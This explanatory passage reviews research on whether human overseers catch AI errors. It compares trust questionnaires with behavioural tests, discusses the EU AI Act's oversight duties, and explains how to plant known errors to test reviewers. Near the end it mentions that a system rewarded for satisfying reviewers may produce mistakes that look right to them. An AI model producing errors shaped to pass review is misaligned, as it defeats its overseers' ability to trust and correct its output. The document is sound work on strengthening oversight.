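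Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with AI recommendations. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to improve results because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this had little effect on their results. Most of the shortfall was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have helped little, unless it also helped them recognise the AI's mistakes.

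Another reanalysis shows that some experiments can't reveal much about how well people combine their judgement with a system's. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even if they had chosen ideally between the AI's answers and their own, they would hardly have beaten following the AI every time.

Guo and colleagues' method applies only when a person chooses between two answers, so it doesn't fit someone who blends two numbers or thinks of a third answer after seeing the output.

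### Right answers and first answers in practice

| Measure | A | B | Needs right answers | Needs first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | No | No |
| Switch rate | 74% | 74% | No | Yes |
| Overreliance, underreliance | 70%, 5% | 55%, 1% | Yes | No |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.1 | 2.1 | Yes | No |
| Relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance | 83%, 43% | 96%, 64% | Yes | Yes |
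| Reliance loss, discrimination loss | 29%, 57% | 29%, 14% | Yes | Yes |

Every measure that distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate reliance requires someone to know the right answers, and employers often don't. If employers could get those answers cheaply, they might not need the AI system or the reviewer. They can pay experts to re-examine a sample of cases, wait until the outcomes are known, or plant known errors.

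Errors are also rare, so estimates of catch rates are imprecise. A caught 6 of 20 errors (30%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. B caught 45%, with an interval of about 26% to 66%. An employer who saw only these 100 cases couldn't be confident that B was the better reviewer. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between their catch rates, the employer would need about 160 errors per reviewer. That takes 800 cases per reviewer if the system is wrong 20% of the time and 16,000 if it is wrong 1% of the time. Seeding errors is useful because it reduces the number of cases needed.

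Sensitivity also has no finite value when a reviewer makes no mistakes of one kind. If B had rejected no right outputs, for example, z(0%) would be minus infinity. The usual solution, which Peters and Scharlau also use, is to add 0.5 to every count. B's d' would then be about 2.4 with no wrong rejections and 2.0 with one, so a single case makes a noticeable difference.

Asking people for their own answers before they see the system's advice makes them do the work twice. It can also change how much they rely on the system, as it did when Spillner and colleagues had people predict which students would drop out. Peters and Scharlau collected first answers in a separate session, where participants sorted 216 images alone. One to ten days later, participants sorted the same images with advice.

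But people don't always give the same answer twice. When participants had been right in the first session and the advice agreed with them, they still gave the wrong answer in the second session about 9% of the time. The advice can't have persuaded them to do that. Some of the apparent switches towards the system's answer were probably inconsistency too, so an experiment of this kind should include a group that answers twice without any advice.

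The overreliance and underreliance rates and d' are enough for an employer that only wants to know whether overseers catch errors. To find out whether the system misled an overseer or the overseer would have been wrong anyway, the employer also needs the answer the overseer gave before seeing the system's.

### Long reports and agent actions

Many tasks that people use AI for have no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on appropriate reliance had mostly used classification tasks, where people can accept or reject each answer. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) points out that standard measures depend on answers that can be verified, but the quality of a text a student writes with a chatbot is a matter of judgement.

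One solution is to divide the output into parts that a reviewer can check. *EnterpriseVal* uses units such as sentences and cited passages. Suppose a report contains 40 factual claims, 4 of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects 2 of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 1 of the others. The catch rate is 50% (2/4) and the underreliance rate is about 3% (1/36). These rates are useful, but they give a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong drug dose, and they don't include important omissions from the report.

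*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests measuring how much of an output a person adopts, for example by counting words or suggestions. This has the same weakness as the agreement rate, because a person may be right to keep every word of a good draft. The paper also suggests looking at outcomes, but when someone asks for advice or a plan, these may take days or weeks to appear, and other things will have affected them by then.

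Researchers can also measure overreliance on tasks that have no single good answer, by planting suggestions that are clearly bad. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people listed unusual uses for a paperclip and could copy suggestions from an AI assistant. Half of the suggestions were plausible, and ten were meant to be impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread. The study measured overreliance by counting the impossible suggestions each person submitted.

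That is a neat way to measure errors in an open-ended task, but the planted errors must be indisputably wrong. The "impossible" uses included screwing in loose screws, which someone might manage with a bent paperclip if the screw was small. Participants also knew they could copy any number of suggestions without penalty, so some may have submitted ideas they didn't believe in.

An employer can test people who oversee AI agents by planting dangerous actions among ordinary ones. In a test of this kind that Anthropic commissioned, refusals of the dangerous actions fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% late in a long one. Interpreting that fall requires knowing how often the testers refused safe commands. Suppose they refused 3% of safe commands at the start. If only their criterion had changed, making them more willing to approve any command, that rate would have fallen to about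 0.5%. If it was still 3% at the end, they had become worse at recognising danger.

Agents also act in sequences, so it matters when the overseer steps in. Suppose an agent deletes a backup at step 12 and would overwrite the original database at step 30. An overseer who stops it at step 20 has missed the deletion but saved the database, so neither "accepted" nor "rejected" accurately describes what they did. A better score would be the share of the damage they prevented, but measuring that requires a test environment where researchers can let the agent continue and see what it would have destroyed.

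## Do trust questionnaires mislead evaluations of oversight?

Trust questionnaires mislead an evaluation of oversight when they take the place of a test of whether overseers catch errors. They make two mistaken inferences tempting:

- "Our overseers are sceptical of the system, so they will catch its errors."
- "Our overseers trust the system, so they aren't checking it."

To stop an error, an overseer has to check the output, notice the error and reject the output. Suppose a sceptical overseer checks 80% of outputs but can't see the source documents, and so notices only half the errors in the outputs they check. Rejecting an output means filling in a long form, so they reject only three-quarters of the errors they notice. They stop 30% of all errors (0.80 × 0.50 × 0.75). A more trusting overseer in another department checks only 50% of outputs, but has the source documents on the screen,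 notices 90% of the errors in the outputs they check and rejects 95% of the errors they notice. That overseer stops 43% of all errors. The two overseers' trust ratings are some evidence of how much each checks, but almost none of how many errors they notice or reject once they check.

There is some support for inferring that people who trust a system don't check it. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the model more consulted the documents less, but trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation. An overseer may also trust a system because they have checked hundreds of its outputs and found few mistakes.

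An employer who wrongly assumes that sceptical overseers catch errors will leave a useless safeguard in place, and the errors will reach customers or patients. This is more dangerous than wrongly assuming that trusting overseers don't check, which may waste money on retraining them.

### Evaluations that rely on attitudes

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that trust and preference had become the main focus in evaluating explainable AI, meaning systems that give reasons for their outputs. They cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. An evaluator who chose between those explanations by trust score would have picked the misleading ones.

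EU law addresses over-reliance through overseers' awareness of it rather than their trust in the system. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

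People can easily be aware of automation bias and still be subject to it. In the Pakistan trial, flawed recommendations lowered the physicians' scores even though the physicians had been trained to use AI critically. A company might nevertheless offer a training certificate or a quiz as evidence that it had met this requirement, because both are easy to document.

Besides awareness, Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect and address anomalies. That is a better reason to demand a test, since a company can hardly show that overseers can detect anomalies without testing them on some.

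The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* points out that the awareness requirement is also hard to enforce. It adds that the Act focuses on the providers of AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Context includes an employer's quotas and deadlines, which providers have little control over.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Europe's standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, by October 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025). A company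 that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The other standards are still in development, so their drafters could ask for tests of whether overseers catch errors.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect of them. Green argued that the policies therefore do harm by creating a false sense of security and making it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

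This puts the burden of proof in the right place. Green's evidence shows that people often fail as overseers, but they may do better when a design makes errors much easier to see, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' marked mazes did. An agency can find out whether its own overseers have this advantage only by testing them, and a survey of their attitudes wouldn't provide the evidence Green asks for.

### Designs that people trusted more but used worse

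In their 2020 paper, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues directly compared trust and error-catching. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI gave an answer for each photograph and was right 75% of the time. For half of the photographs, 65 of the participants saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. For the other half, they saw four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar.

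| | Ingredient list | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Share who trusted this version more | 65% | 35% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI more with the ingredient list but caught more of its errors with the photographs. Because there were only two possible answers, the last row also shows the share of the AI's errors that people caught. When the AI was right, the small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. If an employer had picked the version that staff trusted more, the share of errors caught would have been 15 percentage points lower, with almost no benefit in return. The researchers repeated the experiment with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

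The ratings also depended on what people were doing when they gave them. In a companion experiment, 183 people saw similar explanations but predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own. They trusted the version with photographs more (3.55 against 3.40). Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study its explanations, whereas people making a decision can ignore them. Staff who rate a tool during a guided demonstration might likewise prefer a different version from the one they would prefer when using it for work.

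In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether a design could make people think harder. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, and some of these also saw a warning when the AI was unsure. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Another group worked without AI.

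This table shows how well people picked the ingredient to replace when the AI had picked the wrong one, and how they rated the designs.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use it frequently (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

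The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people rated them slightly lower, which the paper's abstract describes as a trade-off. People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the differences in trust and preference were not significant. Someone looking only at the ratings would therefore mostly have missed that the forcing designs were much safer. Overall accuracy at picking the ingredient was also nearly the same (56% with the AI shown immediately, 57% with the forcing designs), so it would not have shown the difference in safety either.

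The ratings distinguished between people better than between designs. Participants who trusted the AI more followed its wrong choices more often and did worse on the meals it got wrong. A questionnaire might therefore have helped identify the people most at risk of being misled, but not the design that would have protected them.

It is less certain that overreliance reliably falls when people are forced to think. When Buçinca and colleagues counted only cases where people copied both the ingredient the AI chose to remove and the replacement it chose, the reduction from 30% to 26% was not significant. The three forcing designs also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first is what helped.

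Later comparisons have produced conflicting results. Spillner and colleagues mention a study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed less with an AI system, but in their own experiment on student records, answering first increased overreliance. They suggest that people who had spent time on a first answer were more open to the AI's suggestion. They advise testing a design in the workflow where people will use it, which is sensible given how much the results vary.

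### Telling people to be sceptical

If distrust made people better overseers, an employer could improve oversight by telling staff to be wary. Peters and Scharlau tested this in the four experiments of their image-sorting study. In two, people sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out from examples, and in the other two they sorted real photographs from AI-generated pictures. One experiment of each kind took place in a laboratory and the other online.

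Before the second session, in which the simulated AI gave advice, all participants read that it had done very well in a validation test but could still make errors. Half also read that its errors might be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to less obvious ones, and that participants should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The three best performers in each setting won a bonus, which was €40 in the laboratory.

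The AI was correct on about 90% of the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, before returning to 90% for the last 72. Five times during the task, participants rated how much they trusted, distrusted and used the AI's advice.

| | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| Accepted right advice | 85.9% | 85.1% |
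| Improvement in d' over working alone | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The sceptical instruction made almost no difference. The two improvements in d', a measure of how well people told the image categories apart, have overlapping intervals. In more detailed comparisons, people who read the sceptical instruction benefited slightly less from right advice, and any protection against wrong advice was too small to be clear. Only one of the four experiments, which used shapes in the laboratory, showed a benefit. Peters and Scharlau describe the overall result as no change in performance, with a small tendency to get worse.

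This is good evidence against relying on a single warning, but weaker evidence about distrust itself. People who read the sceptical instruction reported only about 0.16 points more distrust on the seven-point scale, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The instruction may have failed because it didn't make people distrustful, which isn't surprising, since the same instructions also described how good the AI was.

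The spell of bad advice was a more forceful way to change people's opinions. According to the paper's results and conclusion, trust had fallen and distrust had risen by the end of that spell, and neither recovered when the advice improved. Paderborn University's *AI study shows* quotes Peters saying the same. The abstract states the opposite, that trust rose and distrust fell, and the signs of the coefficients in the regression tables seem to fit the abstract. A fall in trust is much more plausible, but the result needs checking against the published data before anyone builds on it.

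If trust did fall, people ended the task more suspicious of the AI but used it as they had before. Their d' was about 2.0 before the bad spell, 1.3 to 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. Peters and Scharlau had expected people to get better at rejecting wrong advice after seeing so much of it, but found no improvement. A manager who surveyed them at the end would have found more distrust than at the start, and might have wrongly concluded that they had become more careful.

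Some other warnings have worked better. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns for which the AI's recommendations were wrong, people who had read a warning about AI errors made mistakes 32% of the time in the first phase and 15% in the second, compared with 35% and 24% for those who hadn't. The warning removed very little of the harm in the first phase, when people who worked without AI were wrong only 4% of the time on those patterns.

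Peters and Scharlau also describe a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer did reduce overreliance. The disclaimer stayed on the screen throughout, which may be more effective than a warning that people read once and forget.

### What questionnaires are good for

The best argument for trust questionnaires is that they help explain behaviour. Suppose two teams each catch 30% of errors, but one trusts the system and the other doesn't. The trusting team may not know how often the system fails, so showing them recent errors could help. The distrustful team already expects errors, so the employer should look for another cause, such as too little time, missing documents or a manager who sides with the software. An employer who had only the catch rates might give both teams the same training.

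Questionnaires also help predict whether people will use a system at all. In Patton's truck-dispatching experiment, the students who never switched the aid on trusted it less than the others did. An employer about to introduce a tool would want to know if half the staff expected it to be useless, because they might refuse it or find ways around it. Spillner and colleagues recommend asking about people's perceptions when the aim includes making a system usable and acceptable, and measuring behaviour when the aim is effective collaboration.

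Trust ratings can also be informative about individuals. In the Paderborn experiments, people's average trust correlated at .37 with how often they accepted advice and at .43 with how often they switched to it. These correlations are higher than most of the earlier ones, perhaps because each person rated their trust five times during the task, which reduces noise.

However, people who trusted the AI more gained more from its right advice (trust correlated with the change in their performance at .38) and lost more from its wrong advice (−.39). So the ratings predicted how much people relied on the AI, but not whether they relied on it only when it was right, which is what an overseer's employer needs to know.

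A drop in reported trust is easy to measure and can also be a sign that a system has gone wrong, although it may come late. The Paderborn participants' trust ratings didn't change substantially when the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, but did after it fell further. An employer who waited for staff to report lower trust could therefore miss a rise in the error rate from 10% to 25%.

Asking people what they do may be better than asking how they feel. After the bad spell, the Paderborn participants' performance and their ratings of how much they used the advice returned to their earlier levels, but their trust did not. Answers to questions such as "How many of today's outputs did you compare with the source?" should be easier to interpret than a trust score, though people may exaggerate how much they check.

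Trust questions also have the advantage of being quick. If a question takes ten seconds, 200 overseers can answer it in about half an hour of staff time in total. Testing each of them on 100 planted errors, at three minutes per error, would take 1,000 hours. It makes sense to ask the question often and run the test less often, as long as nobody treats the answers as test results.

### How to test overseers

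A sound way to evaluate oversight is to plant known errors in ordinary work and count how many the overseers catch. Airport security already does something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The test that Anthropic commissioned, in which a dangerous command replaced one of a coding agent's ordinary requests, is a close equivalent for AI. An employer could run such a test in five steps.

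1. **Collect errors.** The best source is mistakes the system has really made, sorted by how much harm they would do and how hard they are to spot. Experts should agree that each one is wrong.
2. **Plant them in normal work.** Overseers should have their usual number of cases, deadlines, software and paperwork. Someone else has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that get through before they do harm.
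3. **Count both kinds of mistake.** Alongside the catch rate, the employer needs a wrong-rejection rate, the share of sound outputs that overseers reject. Experts have to confirm that a sample of the outputs is sound.
4. **Compare the results with having no overseer.** The employer should work out what would have happened if every output had taken effect unchecked.
5. **Ask about trust afterwards.** Asking beforehand might make people more alert than usual. The employer should link each rating to the same person's results, so that it can help to explain them.

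The comparison with no overseer matters because oversight can do more harm than good. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 insurance claims and gets 20 wrong, at a cost of £500 each. With no overseer, the errors cost £10,000. An overseer who catches 45% of the errors lets 11 through, which cost £5,500. The overseer also wrongly rejects 3% of the 980 sound decisions, or about 29, and the overseer's time costs £1,000.

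If a wrong rejection costs £20 for a second look, the total is about £7,100, and the overseer saves the company and its customers £2,900. If each wrong rejection instead costs £150 because it delays a payment that someone urgently needs, the same 45% catch rate results in a total of about £10,900, which is worse than having no overseer.

It also helps to have some people do the task without the AI, as Buçinca and colleagues did in 2021. Without that comparison, one might have concluded that the meals the AI got wrong were too hard.

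Researchers might eventually add measures of attention. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* argues that ratings and reliance are relevant but insufficient, and suggests visual attention as a further indicator. Its experiments found that attention also depended on how hard the images were to categorise, so a long look at an output isn't necessarily a sign of distrust. Measuring attention might help explain why someone missed an error, but evaluations would still need to count the errors caught.

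### How many errors to plant

A small test gives only a very rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. Reviewer B caught 9 of 20 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 66%, so in the long run B might miss anywhere from about a third to three-quarters of errors. With 45 catches out of 100, the interval narrows to between 36% and 55%. Estimating a catch rate near 45% to within five percentage points takes about 380 errors.

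Even a perfect score on a small test leaves some doubt about an overseer's true catch rate. If an overseer catches all 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 84% to 100%. That much uncertainty may be acceptable for checking invoices, but not for checking drug doses.

An employer who wants to measure a team's performance can pool its members' results. Twenty overseers who each review 20 planted errors provide 400 results, which would give a margin of error of about five points if all the overseers were equally good. If their true catch rates typically differ from the average by 20 points, the margin is nearly ten. In that case, adding overseers reduces the margin more than giving the same people more errors to review.

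Whether a rough answer is enough depends on the decision. In the cheaper version of the insurance example, even a catch rate of 26% would bring the total cost to about £9,000, less than the £10,000 for having no overseer. So if the wrong-rejection rate is reliable, 20 planted errors are enough to justify keeping the overseer. Telling whether a new screen layout has helped would take more planted errors.

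Planting errors more often would shorten the test but make it less realistic. If each overseer reviews 200 outputs a day and the employer plants errors in 1% of them, each overseer sees two a day and needs ten days to see 20. At 10%, one day would be enough. But someone who finds errors all day has a reason to keep looking for them, so the catch rate might be much higher than in normal work, where errors are rare.

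### Objections to planting errors

The most obvious problem is that overseers may learn to recognise the tests. For example, planted errors might all involve swapped digits, carry an odd date or arrive on Monday mornings. Suppose an overseer rejects 30% of planted errors because they look like tests, and catches 40% of the rest. The measured catch rate is then 58% (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40), but the overseer catches only 40% of similar real errors.

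Tests are harder to recognise when the employer builds them from the system's own past mistakes, plants them at random times and uses each one only once. The employer can also plant decoys, which are sound outputs with the same odd date or format as the tests. An overseer who reacts to those features will reject the decoys too. The best check is to compare the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real ones that experts find later. If overseers catch 60% of the planted errors but 35% of equally difficult real ones, the test overstates how well they catch real errors.

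Overseers who know they are being tested may work more carefully, even if they can't recognise the tests. The catch rate is then a poor estimate of how they would do without testing. This isn't a problem if the employer keeps testing at a low rate, because the extra care becomes part of normal work. But if a company runs only one well-advertised test a year, its overseers can relax afterwards, and the catch rate may not reflect their normal work.

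Overseers may reasonably resent being tricked. An employer can reduce this resentment by telling them that some outputs are tests, without saying which, and by using the results to improve the work rather than to punish people. Punishing missed errors would also distort the results, because overseers would protect themselves by rejecting anything slightly odd.

Some planted errors are dangerous. A false dose in a real patient's record could harm the patient if the person with the list of planted errors is off sick. Hospitals should use invented patients or a simulation, and companies testing whether people approve destructive commands should use commands that do nothing when approved. These precautions make the test a little less realistic, but they reduce the risk of harm.

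The hardest objection to answer is that people can plant only errors they have already thought of. A new version of a system may fail in ways that no earlier version did, and a system rewarded in training for satisfying reviewers may make mistakes that look right to them. Overseers who catch 90% of the old mistakes could therefore miss almost all of the new ones. To find unfamiliar errors, experts have to examine a random sample of real outputs from scratch, including ones that the overseers approved. If 1% of outputs are wrong, experts would have to examine about 2,000 to find 20 errors, but these would include kinds of mistake that nobody had thought to plant.
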